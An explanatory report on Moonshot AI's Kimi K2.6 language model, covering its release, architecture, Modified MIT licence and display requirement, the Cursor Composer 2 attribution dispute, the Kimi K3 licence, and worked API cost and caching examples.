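# Kimi K2.6: licence, prices and first-day availability

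## What did Moonshot AI release on 20 April 2026?

On 20 April 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, a large language model. Such a model is a program that has learned to generate text from large amounts of existing text, which lets it answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University, founded Moonshot in March 2023, and the company launched its chatbot, Kimi, that October. Alibaba and Tencent are among Moonshot's largest investors.

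Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 through several channels on Monday 20 April 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K2.6*, lists the Kimi website, the Kimi app, a paid interface for programmers and the company's coding assistant, Kimi Code. Moonshot also put the model's files on Hugging Face, a site where AI developers publish their models, according to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.6 on Kimi Chat and APIs* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) appeared the same day, and Caixin's *Moonshot AI Launches New Model With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2026), published on Tuesday, dates the release to Monday. TestingCatalog also reported that a K2.6 Code Preview had entered beta testing on 13 April.

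The website offered four settings. K2.6 Instant replies quickly, and K2.6 Thinking reasons before it replies. K2.6 Agent does research and produces slides, websites, documents and spreadsheets. An agent here is a model running in a loop, in which it calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. K2.6 Agent Swarm divides a big job among up to 300 agents, which work at the same time and can take 4,000 steps between them. The previous model, K2.5, could use 100 agents and 1,500 steps.

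### What is in the download

The files on Hugging Face contain the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who has them can run the model without Moonshot's servers. "Open weights" describes K2.6 more exactly than "open source", the term Moonshot uses. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the training data or methods. Outsiders can therefore use and modify the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. The weights come under a modified MIT licence, which allows commercial use and requires only very large products to display the model's name.

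K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. K2.6 can use only some of its parameters at a time because it is a mixture-of-experts model. The dimensions on its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K2.6*, show where both numbers come from.

Every token passes through 61 layers in turn. One is an ordinary layer that uses all its parameters every time. Each of the other 60 contains 384 experts, small networks that sit side by side, plus one shared expert that every token uses. For each token, the layer selects 8 of the 384 and leaves the rest idle. An expert consists of three grids of numbers, each 7,168 by 2,048, which makes about 44 million parameters. So:

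- All the selectable experts together: 384 × 60 × 44 million, or about 1.01 trillion parameters.
- The experts at work on one token: 9 × 60 × 44 million, or about 24 billion parameters.

The remaining 8 billion or so parameters are in the parts of the network that every token uses, chiefly the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it.

K2.6 selects eight experts for each token in each layer, which SiliconANGLE simplifies to using eight experts to answer a prompt. Even a short reply therefore uses many experts, and nobody can know in advance which ones. As a result, a machine running the model does roughly as much arithmetic as it would for a 32-billion-parameter model, but has to keep all one trillion parameters in memory.

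Moonshot eased the memory problem with INT4 quantization, storing parameters as 4-bit integers. A trillion parameters would take up about half a terabyte at 4 bits each, compared with about 2 terabytes at 16 bits, a common size for model weights. A 4-bit integer can take only sixteen values, and rounding a finished model's parameters that coarsely tends to degrade the model. Moonshot therefore built the rounding into training, as it had for K2 Thinking and K2.5, so the model learned to work with the coarse numbers. The model card calls this "native INT4".

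Half a terabyte is still far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most people who want to use an open-weights model of this size go to an inference provider, or host, which runs the model on its own machines and sells access. One host, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, announced K2.6 on its Workers AI service on the day of the release, in *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026).

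### Tokens, thinking and the cache

Moonshot also hosts the model itself and offers access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. A developer's software sends text to Moonshot's servers, with a key that identifies the account, and receives the model's reply. Moonshot accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a developer whose software already works with one of those companies' models can often switch by changing the address, the key and the model's name.

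Moonshot AI charges for API use by the token. According to the rule of thumb in its *Model Pricing*, a token is three or four characters of ordinary English; a short common word is usually one token and a very long word several. Input is everything the developer's software sends. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6 Pricing for API and Membership* (2026), this includes the user's prompt, any standing instructions and the conversation so far. Output is everything the model writes, and it costs more than input because the model has to generate it one token at a time.

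Much of that output may be reasoning that the user never asked to see. K2.6 answers directly in instant mode, but in thinking mode it first writes out its reasoning, which Moonshot AI bills as output. According to Moonshot's guide to thinking models, reasoning and answer both count toward the developer's limit on reply length. According to its general help pages, Moonshot charges for the tokens in the request plus the tokens the model generates. Even a short answer can therefore be expensive, because the reasoning can be long. In its own tests on hard exam questions, Moonshot let K2.6 write up to 98,304 tokens per reply.

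At launch, Kimi K2.6 cost $0.95 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.6 Pricing*. The exception was input that counted as a cache hit, meaning the server had recently processed the same text and could reuse that work, which cost $0.16 per million tokens.

A programmer might send K2.6 a file and a request to fix a bug in it, totalling 20,000 tokens. The server hasn't processed the file before, so all 20,000 are cache misses. The model outputs 4,000 tokens: 3,000 of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer. The programmer then asks a follow-up question of 100 tokens. The model has no memory between requests, so the programmer's software sends the file, the first request, the answer and the new question. This time the first 20,000 tokens can be cache hits, and at most 1,100 are new.

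The cache discount applies to the beginning of a request, up to the first point where it differs from an earlier one, so a developer who changes a word near the top loses the discount on everything after it. The discount hardly matters for a single question, but it matters a lot for an agent, which may reread the same history hundreds or thousands of times on a long task. In one demonstration in the launch post, K2.6 spent more than 12 hours rewriting and speeding up the code that runs a small language model on a Mac, and made over 4,000 tool calls.

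By default, the 3,000 reasoning tokens in the bug-fixing example drop out of the conversation after the first reply. Developers can switch on a setting called "preserve thinking", which sends earlier reasoning back with each new request. In the model card's example, the model lists five numbers in its reasoning and tells the user three of them, and the user then asks for the other two. The model can answer only if it can still see its reasoning. Moonshot recommends the setting for coding agents, and the preserved reasoning counts as input in later requests.

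All of this has to fit within the context window, the most text the model can take into account at once. For K2.6 this is 262,144 tokens (usually written 256K), or about 790,000 to 1.05 million characters of English by Moonshot's rule of thumb. Long agent runs can fill the window, so in some tests Moonshot discarded all but the latest round of tool results whenever the conversation passed a threshold. In another test it did not do this, and counted any task that exceeded the window as failed.

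### How good Moonshot said it was

In Moonshot's launch table, K2.6 scores 58.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. K2.6 comes first in four of the 31 rows that give a score for at least one of these rivals. It comes last on four of the five tests of reasoning and knowledge, though usually by a few points. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, for example, it scores 90.5 and the others score between 91.3 and 94.3. It beats K2.5 in every row. Moonshot ran K2.6's tests itself, using its own framework for the SWE-Bench family, so a lead of 0.9 points is weak evidence that K2.6 is better than GPT-5.4. The table supports little more than the conclusion that K2.6 is close to the leading closed models of early 2026 and well ahead of K2.5 at agent work.

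The comparison was also soon out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 came out days after K2.6, too late for Moonshot to include them. However, Moonshot compared K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 even though Anthropic had already published results for the newer Claude Opus 4.7. Moonshot took some of its rivals' scores from the Opus 4.7 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model).

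### Where K2.6 falls in the Kimi family

Moonshot has brought out a new Kimi model every few months since the middle of 2025.

| Model | Released |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | **20 April 2026** |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026; weights on 27 July |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 11 September 2026, in Kimi Code |
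| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026; weights by 5 November |

Moonshot released K2.6's weights and paid services together, but it sold the K3 models before releasing their weights. K3 was on sale for eleven days before its weights were released, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 27 July in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. When K3.1 Pro reached the API on 23 October, Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) quoted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face.

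How a new release affects K2.6 users depends on how they access the model. API customers request "kimi-k2.6" by name and will receive it until Moonshot withdraws it. Moonshot closed the K2 series to newly registered API users on 31 October 2026 and plans to retire the whole series by the end of December. Kimi Code subscribers request "kimi-for-coding", a name that stays the same when Moonshot changes the model it refers to. That model was K2.5 early in 2026, and in September Moonshot moved subscribers to K2.8 Preview without requiring them to change any settings, according to the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网's *月之暗面Kimi K2.8 Preview模型今日全量上线Kimi Code* (2026)). Only people who downloaded the weights, or who use a host that did, can keep using K2.6 after Moonshot stops serving it.

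K2.6 accepts text, images and video, but at launch Moonshot described video as experimental and supported it only on its own API. Kimi Code came as a benefit of the Kimi membership, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code*, while the API used a separate account with no subscription.

| Way to get K2.6 | What the user gets | Paid in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from Hugging Face | The model's files | No fee to Moonshot; the user's own or rented hardware |
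| Kimi website and app | Chat and agent modes | Free for basic chat; monthly membership for more |
| Moonshot's API | Replies sent to the developer's software | Tokens, as used |
| Kimi Code | A coding assistant in the terminal or code editor | Monthly membership |
| Outside hosts, such as Cloudflare | Replies from the host's machines | Usually tokens, at the host's own prices |

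## What does the Modified MIT licence allow and require?

Anyone can download K2.6's weights for free, but a business also needs permission to use them. Copyright law normally forbids copying, altering or selling someone else's software without the owner's permission. Moonshot AI grants this permission in a short licence, the Modified MIT License, which covers both the code and the weights, according to its model card.

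Programmers like the original MIT licence because it is short and imposes almost no duties. Moonshot AI kept the MIT wording and added one sentence at the end. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025), an early version for the K2 family, fits on a single page.

### Rights, notice and disclaimer

The licence grants permission free of charge "to any person obtaining a copy" of the software. That person may use, copy and change the model, merge it with other software, publish it and sell copies. They may also sublicense it, which means granting permissions to others. The licence sets no limits on purpose, country or industry.

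These rights cover most of what a business would want to do with a language model. A company can run K2.6 on its own machines and charge for the replies. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further on its own examples) and sell the result under a new name.

The company can also keep its changes secret. The MIT text has no "copyleft" rule like the one in the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to offer the changed source code on the same terms. A hospital group could therefore fine-tune K2.6 on its own records and never share the new weights.

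In return, anyone who passes on a copy of the software must include Moonshot's copyright line and the permission text. A company that runs K2.6 on a server and sends its customers only the replies isn't passing on a copy, so this requirement doesn't apply.

People who redistribute the whole package must keep a second notice, because two of K2.6's code files contain code that Moonshot copied from DeepSeek-V3. LittleDesignSolution's *THIRD_PARTY_NOTICES*, in a Hugging Face user's republished copy of K2.6, lists both files under the plain MIT licence, with a 2023 DeepSeek copyright line. That licence doesn't require large products to display DeepSeek's name, so Moonshot could use the code without naming DeepSeek on the Kimi website.

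In the rest of the MIT text, Moonshot supplies the model "as is" and disclaims liability for the results of its use. If K2.6 deletes a customer's database while acting as an agent, the company that deployed it can't expect compensation from Moonshot under this licence. Moonshot also gives no warranty of noninfringement, meaning it does not promise that the model is free of other people's legal claims. This matters more than it would for an ordinary program because Moonshot has not disclosed the training data, so buyers cannot check it.

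### The added sentence

Moonshot's addition to the MIT licence applies to commercial products and services that use the model or a derivative work of it. Once such a product or service earns over $20 million a month, or over 100 million people actively use it each month, its owner must "prominently display" the model's name on the user interface. The revenue threshold equals $240 million a year, which few products built on a language model reach.

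The owner of a product that large must show a credit on the screen, but the licence does not require them to pay Moonshot, ask permission or report any figures.

The name the licence requires has changed with the model. The 2025 text requires "Kimi K2". When K2.5 came out, the Hacker News users Tepix and dheera quoted a version that requires "Kimi K2.5". For K2.6 the required name is "Kimi K2.6", according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that took the detail from the technology outlet The Decoder. That evidence is second-hand, but it fits the pattern. *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*, on the wiki systems-analysis.ru, also describes the K2 licences as requiring "the applicable Kimi model name". A large product that moved from K2.5 to K2.6 would have to change its label.

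### Four users of the weights

A start-up that earns $50,000 a month selling lawyers a contract-checking tool, and runs K2.6 on rented machines, owes Moonshot no payment. It can give the tool any name and doesn't have to credit Moonshot or tell customers which model it uses. If it ships the weights to law firms to run in their own offices, it must include the copyright and permission notices with each copy.

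A writing app that earns $25 million a month must display "Kimi K2.6", even if it has only 50,000 subscribers, because its revenue is over the $20 million threshold. If its revenue falls to $19 million a month, the requirement seems to lapse. However, the licence gives no measuring period, and the requirement could start and stop from month to month for a product that earns around $20 million.

The requirement to display the Kimi name also covers derivative works, including fine-tuned models. A company may train K2.6 on its own data and sell the new model as its own, without mentioning Kimi, as long as the product stays under both thresholds. If it passes either one, the company must show the name. The licence sets no amount of extra training after which a model stops counting as a derivative.

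A host such as Cloudflare may set any price and keep all the revenue. Once its service passes a threshold, it has to display the name "Kimi K2.6", but this adds almost no burden because its catalogue already lists the model by that name for customers to choose. The licence therefore gave hosts no reason to negotiate with Moonshot before selling K2.6.

### What the wording leaves unclear

Moonshot added a sentence about commercial products to a licence written for ordinary software, without defining any of the new terms. Most users will never notice, but the undefined terms raise several concerns for companies near the thresholds.

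As written, the revenue threshold applies to the product or service, not to the company that owns it. A huge company with a small K2.6 product therefore appears not to have to display the name. The requirement is less clear when the model is a small part of a large product. Suppose an office suite earns $500 million a month and K2.6 runs one button that summarises emails. On a literal reading, the suite is the product, so its owner must display the name. The owner could reply that the summarising feature is the relevant service and earns nothing by itself, and the text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

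It is also unclear who counts as "you" in the licence. A company that uses K2.6 through a host's API doesn't receive or copy the weights, and its contract is with the host, so it may never have accepted the licence. Yet the display requirement applies wherever the model "is used for" a large commercial product, which fits that company's use. A host could settle this by including the display requirement in its own terms of service.

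Internal use raises a similar problem. A bank that gives K2.6 only to its staff has no commercial K2.6 product and earns no revenue from the tool, so it should not have to credit the model. But suppose the bank's engineers use K2.6 to write the code of a payment app with 120 million users. The requirement could be read as covering that app, because the model was used to build it. The more natural reading is that it covers only products that run the model, since otherwise a company would have to credit every model its programmers had ever consulted, though the wording does not rule out the broader reading.

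The licence places no restriction on K2.6's output, and a report or program that K2.6 has written is not a copy of K2.6. Distillation, in which a developer trains a second model on K2.6's answers, is the difficult case. The second model contains none of K2.6's parameters, so it would be hard to call it a "derivative work", but the developer has again arguably used K2.6 for the product.

The licence requires the name to be displayed "prominently" but sets no size, position or duration. A line beside the chat box would surely be enough, unlike a mention several pages into the legal notices. Products without a screen, such as a telephone assistant, have no obvious place to put the name.

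The position of Moonshot's added sentence could matter in court. The MIT text grants its rights "subject to the following conditions" and then states the notice duty, but Moonshot put its sentence at the very end, after the disclaimer. It is therefore open to argument whether the display duty is a condition of the permission or a separate promise. Someone who breaks a condition loses the permission and may be infringing copyright, but someone who breaks a promise may owe only damages, which would be hard to quantify for a missing label.

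### Is it open source?

People have disputed Moonshot's use of the term "open source" since the first K2 came out in July 2025. Hacker News user satvikpendem wrote at the time, "This is not open source", and pointed to the restrictions on users above a certain size. The comment drew 27 replies.

The usual standard is the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI). K2.6's licence meets the central criteria, since anyone may redistribute, modify and sell the model. It may not meet the criteria that forbid discrimination against persons or groups, discrimination against fields of endeavour, and terms tied to a particular technology or style of interface.

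Moonshot's defenders can argue that the licence excludes nobody. A company with a billion users gets the same rights as a student, but has to add a label. Open-source licences have required credit for decades, and in 2007 the OSI even approved one, the Common Public Attribution License, that lets an author require products to display an attribution on screen when they start up.

But that licence imposes the same duty on everyone, whereas the duty in Moonshot's applies only to commercial products above a certain size. This difference is the better argument against calling Moonshot's licence open source. The burden is light, but the definition makes no exception for light burdens, and a licence whose terms depend on users' revenue treats some groups worse than others. The requirement to use the "user interface" is a smaller problem, under the criterion on technology. Willison (2026) sides with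 the critics and tags Moonshot's licence "janky-licenses", a label for licences that don't match the OSI definition.

Software companies that check licences automatically may see a more reassuring label. *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the public licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, classifies the text as "Permissive". The term distinguishes licences like MIT from copyleft ones, and it is fair here because nobody has to publish their changes. It doesn't indicate whether the licence meets the Open Source Definition. A company whose software flags only copyleft licences would get no warning about the display duty.

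The closest comparison is Meta's licence for its Llama models. In the same Hacker News thread, the user diggan described Moonshot's sentence as a combination of Llama's requirement to display "Built with Llama" and its threshold of 700 million monthly active users. Moonshot's terms are milder. Meta requires the display from companies of any size, and those above 700 million users also need a separate licence from Meta. A company above Moonshot's thresholds only has to display Moonshot's label.

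K2.6 would fail the OSI's separate Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, under any licence. The definition also requires the code used for training and detailed information about the training data, and Moonshot has not disclosed K2.6's data or methods. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists the previous model's finished weights as available, but reports no weights for the base model (the version before the final rounds of training) and no code in Moonshot's GitHub repository.

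### The same weights on NVIDIA's terms

The right to sublicense lets a distributor add terms to the copies it hands out, and the chipmaker NVIDIA has done so. NVIDIA began offering Moonshot AI's K2.6 on 29 April 2026, nine days after the release. Its reference page puts the trial service under the NVIDIA API Trial Terms of Service and use of the model under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, and lists the Modified MIT License as additional information. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the downloadable package is similar but omits the trial terms.

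So two companies can run the same model under different agreements, depending on where each one got it. NVIDIA describes its version as ready for commercial use, so the extra terms don't limit it to research, but they do give companies more to review. Anyone who wants only Moonshot's terms can download the files from Moonshot's Hugging Face page. Using NVIDIA's version probably doesn't exempt a large product from displaying the name, because NVIDIA can pass on only the rights that Moonshot gave it.

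### Cursor and Composer 2

A month before K2.6 came out, a dispute over K2.5 showed how the display duty might work. Cursor, an AI code editor from the San Francisco company Anysphere, launched the model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Cursor described it as "frontier-level" at coding and charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the launch post did not name any outside model as the starting point.

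An X user who posts as Fynn soon came across the model's internal name while changing the web address to which Cursor sends its requests. The name included "kimi-k2p5-rl", which Fynn read as Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Fynn added, "At least rename the model ID". Çelebi's *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (2026) reproduced the post, and PoweredbyAI's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot* (2026) also quoted that last line.

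Outlets differ on who discovered Cursor's use of Kimi. eWeek wrote that users had spotted the references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credited Kimi employees who had examined the model. Both accounts can be true, since Moonshot's staff had good reason to check the model once the references became public.

Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on a Kimi model. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. He argued that Composer 2 therefore performed differently from K2.5 on benchmarks. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, apologised for the launch post and promised to name the base next time: "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog".

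Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor on 20 March and said it was proud that K2.5 had provided the foundation (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). It added that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and the tools to train them, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Robinson gave the same account, and The Decoder reported that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks. Neither The Decoder nor eWeek quoted anyone from Fireworks.

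Under the public licence alone, Cursor would have had to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in the editor, and a mention in a blog post would not have been enough. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's reported revenue at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. Composer 2 was a derivative work, and Robinson's point about the quarter share would not have exempted Cursor, because the licence sets no minimum share.

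The partnership probably changes the answer, because a copyright owner can give one customer different terms from those it offers the public, and Moonshot's word "authorized" suggests that it did. Neither company published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies waived, altered or forgot the display duty. Moonshot's statement didn't mention attribution either. The case is therefore poor evidence that Cursor broke the licence or that Moonshot doesn't mind when companies ignore it. It does show that the duty is hard to police, because the public learned about the Kimi base from a revealing name that Cursor had left in its software.

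On 18 May Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same K2.5 weights, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Cursor's own later training used 85% of the total computing power this time.

### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot released the weights of its next large model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 under a new licence. The Kimi K3 License, included on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on Hugging Face, requires more than a credit. The licence's name no longer contains "MIT", and Willison noted approvingly that Moonshot consistently called K3 "open weight" and did not try to call the licence open source.

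Much of the permission is the same, and so is the display duty, except that the name is now "Kimi K3". Moonshot also clarified several points in the K2 text. "Software" now expressly includes the weights, and the display duty is one of the numbered conditions, so it is harder to argue that it is only a promise. Internal use is exempt from both that duty and the new hosting rule if the company doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. The bank whose engineers use the model to write a public app would still need legal advice, because the app's code is an output and the public can use it.

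The important change is the hosting rule, which covers "Model as a Service". Moonshot uses this term for giving outsiders access to a language model, for instance through an API, with meaningful control over what goes into it or how it is trained. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and together they take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

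The display duty applies the $20 million figure to one product's revenue in a month, while the hosting rule applies it to the whole corporate group's revenue from any source in a year. The hosting threshold is therefore a twelfth of the display threshold when both are expressed as monthly rates, and it counts much more of a company's revenue. A cloud company that earned $100,000 from K3 and $30 million from renting out storage in a year would exceed it. In its coverage of the release, the blog Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" and noted that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

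A group that has a model-hosting business and enough revenue needs the agreement before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose", not just hosting. Microsoft, which sells access to models on its Azure cloud, would need one even to run K3 inside an ordinary consumer app. A supermarket chain with no hosting business would not need one, even with revenue far above $20 million.

The definition of Model as a Service excludes end-user products that embed K3 in particular features and services that only relay requests to models on other companies' machines. Customers who get K3 from Moonshot or one of its "certified inference partners" are exempt from both the hosting rule and the display duty. Certified hosts therefore have an advantage to offer large apps, which would have to show the name on screen if they ran the weights themselves.

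| User | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a small product | Includes the notices in copies it passes on | Same |
| App earning $25 million a month, owner has no hosting business | Displays "Kimi K2.6" | Displays "Kimi K3", unless it gets the model from Moonshot or a certified partner |
| The same app on a fine-tuned version | Displays "Kimi K2.6" | Displays "Kimi K3", with the same exception |
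| Host in a group earning $15 million a year | Sells access without an agreement | Same |
| Host in a group earning $30 million a year | Sells access without an agreement | Signs an agreement with Moonshot first |

The hosts in the last row have to negotiate for K3, and the licence does not set a price. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report that Moonshot was asking the three companies for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue* gives the same figure. The talks were at an early stage, and Reuters's sources warned that they might not lead to a deal.

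Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese analysis of the talks, listed what the two sides had yet to settle: which revenue to divide, what usage data Moonshot would receive, and how to audit the tokens the clouds sold. It also cautioned that the licence does not set the 30% share. A host that passes $20 million must make a deal, but the share is negotiable. Some smaller clouds had already signed similar deals, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International had announced that it would share token revenue with Moonshot.

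Most of the seven providers that offered K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter at its release charged $15 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot, according to Willison. A 30% revenue share would take $4.50 of that, leaving the host $10.50 to pay for its machines, electricity and staff. A host of K2.6 keeps the whole price. Wallstreetcn found it striking that independent hosts charged nearly the same prices for K3, but had no evidence that Moonshot had set them.

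Other companies still hosted K3 under the agreement. Wallstreetcn counted more than ten providers by the time of the talks, including Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean, and stressed that many of them ran the weights on their own hardware. Some users nevertheless thought that Moonshot had given up the right to call K3 "open". In *I was here!!!*, a Hugging Face discussion thread about K3, one user argued that the model was "not even open weights" because large hosts had to ask permission. K3 does have open weights if the term means weights that anyone can download, but the user is right that cloud companies are restricted in what they can do with them.

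The K3 licence applies to the software that comes with it, so it does not bind K2.6. K2.6 has its own licence, with no hosting rule, no expiry date and no clause that lets Moonshot change the terms later. The MIT text does not contain the word "irrevocable", but developers have long treated its permissions as lasting, and people who already have K2.6 can pass on both the files and the permission. A host that dislikes Moonshot's terms for K3 can therefore keep selling K2.6.

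TechNode reported that companies could deploy K3.1 Pro independently and that Huawei had announced support for it on Huawei's own AI systems, but gave no licence terms. Moonshot has changed at least the required name from one model to the next, and it also changed the rules for hosts between K2.6 and K3, so neither the K2.6 nor the K3 licence is a reliable guide to what a host of K3.1 Pro must sign.

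## What did using the API cost?

The licence is free, but most developers pay for K2.6 by the token. On its own API, Moonshot AI charged $0.95 per million tokens of new input (cache misses), $0.16 for cached input and $4.00 for output. Tax is extra and depends on where the customer lives. Moonshot AI says there is no other platform fee, but there is no permanent free tier either.

At these rates, the programmer's 20,000-token bug-fix request costs about 3.5 cents, with 1.9 cents for the input and 1.6 cents for the output. Reasoning accounts for three-quarters of the output charge. Sending the follow-up question costs less than half a cent.

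### The rise from K2.5

K2.6 cost more than K2.5. Moonshot AI's *Product Pricing* lists K2.5's prices as $0.60 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $3.00 for output, so new input went up by 58%, cached input by 60% and output by 33%.

Unlike K2.5's prices, K2.6's exclude tax. A customer who owes 20% sales tax therefore pays $1.14 per million new input tokens for K2.6, 90% more than for K2.5. Customers could put off the increase by staying on K2.5, which Moonshot did not discontinue until 31 August 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Model List*.

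Some websites list lower prices for K2.6 than Moonshot does. *Kimi K2.6 API Pricing* lists $0.60 for input and $2.50 for output, with a 128K context window. Those figures belong to the original K2, and K2.6's window is twice that size. On 29 April, Price Per Token's *Kimi K2.6 API Pricing 2026* (2026) listed $0.745 and $3.50 and named Moonshot as the provider, though those prices may have come from a reseller's discount. On 21 April, Super Jarvis (2026), in *Kimi K2.6 Pricing*, had copied $0.95 and $4.00 from Moonshot's page, which it called the only source worth quoting.

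### Why an agent pays mostly for rereading

An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, as Cloudflare (2026) noted when it added K2.5 to its service. The cost of running an agent therefore depends more on the cached rate than on the other two rates.

The cost of any job in dollars, with all counts in millions of tokens, is:

cost = hits × 0.16 + misses × 0.95 + output × 4.00

Suppose a coding session has 50 turns, where a turn is one request and the model's reply. The first request has 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and code. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500 (a file or a test result, for example). The second request is therefore 22,000 tokens long, the third 24,000 and the fiftieth 118,000. The 50 requests total 3.45 million tokens.

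The cache misses are the first 20,000 input tokens and the 2,000 that each of the other 49 requests adds, or 118,000 in all. The remaining 3.332 million input tokens are cache hits. The model outputs 50 × 500 tokens, or 25,000.

| | Millions of tokens | Rate per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 3.332 | $0.16 | $0.533 |
| New input | 0.118 | $0.95 | $0.112 |
| Output | 0.025 | $4.00 | $0.100 |
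| **Total** | **3.475** | | **$0.745** |

The session costs about $0.75. Cached input accounts for 72% of that, even though it has the lowest rate. Without caching, the session would cost about $3.38. With caching at K2.5's prices, it would cost about $0.48, so K2.6 is 56% more expensive for this session. The output price rose by a smaller percentage, but this makes little difference because the agent writes so little.

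The calculation assumes the cache works every time, so 97% of the input is a cache hit. Moonshot has reported hit rates above 90% for K3 in coding work, according to Handy AI. At a 90% hit rate, the session would cost $0.92 on K2.6.

A session's cost grows faster than its length, because the agent resends each added token on every later turn. Doubling the session to 100 turns triples the cost, to about $2.28. Two 50-turn sessions would cost $1.49 in total, so a developer saves about a third by starting a new session halfway, provided the second half doesn't need the history of the first.

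### What longer reasoning adds

Developers can switch K2.6's reasoning off for simple requests. When it is on, Moonshot AI's *Using Thinking Models* recommends a limit of at least 16,000 tokens per reply, so that long reasoning doesn't cut off the answer. A 16,000-token reply would cost 6.4 cents. A reply of 98,304 tokens, the limit in Moonshot's exam tests, would cost 39 cents, more than half the price of the whole coding session.

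If K2.6 reasons for an extra 2,000 tokens on each of the 50 turns, generating them costs $0.40. Moonshot AI's *Model differences* tells developers to send all the reasoning back while the model is working through a series of tool calls, so the same tokens also count as input on every later turn. That adds 98,000 new and 2.352 million cached input tokens, which cost another $0.47. The session then costs $1.61, more than twice as much as without the extra reasoning.

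By default, K2.6 drops the old reasoning when the user sends another message. Moonshot AI describes this as the cheaper setting, but it can make that message more expensive. A thread on Moonshot's forum, *Cached tokens drop when tool has interleaved thinking*, explains why for K2.5. Without the old reasoning, the new request stops matching the earlier ones soon after the user's original message, and the server has to process everything after that point again.

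If K2.6's cache works the same way, sending a short follow-up to the longer session costs about $0.10 without the old reasoning and $0.04 with it. Dropping the reasoning makes each later request 100,000 tokens shorter, but the savings take about four more short questions to make up the difference.

### When the cache applies

Caching is automatic for every request, so developers don't have to create or reference a cache, according to Moonshot AI's *Use the Context Caching Feature of Kimi API*. A request can hit the cache only if the previous request had more than 256 tokens, as almost any agent's request will.

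The match has to be exact, so an extra space in a tool definition or a change in field order ends it. Moonshot therefore advises developers to put fixed material, such as documents and tool definitions, first and new questions last. In its guidance for later models, it also warns against putting timestamps and random IDs near the top. If the coding agent put the current time in the first line of each request, almost nothing would match, and the $0.75 session would cost about $3.38.

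Even an exact match can miss the cache, because Moonshot's servers form several clusters, each with its own cache, and a request may go to a cluster that hasn't seen the conversation. In the *Cached tokens drop when tool has interleaved thinking* thread, Moonshot advises giving every request in a conversation the same "prompt_cache_key", a label that makes the system favour the same cluster.

Delays between requests can also cause cache misses. Moonshot controlled how long K2.6's cache lasted and gave developers no figure for it. If the cache expired just before the fiftieth request, that request's input would cost $0.11 instead of $0.02. One miss adds little, but an agent that waits for human approval at every step could lose much of the discount.

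### Top-ups and rate limits

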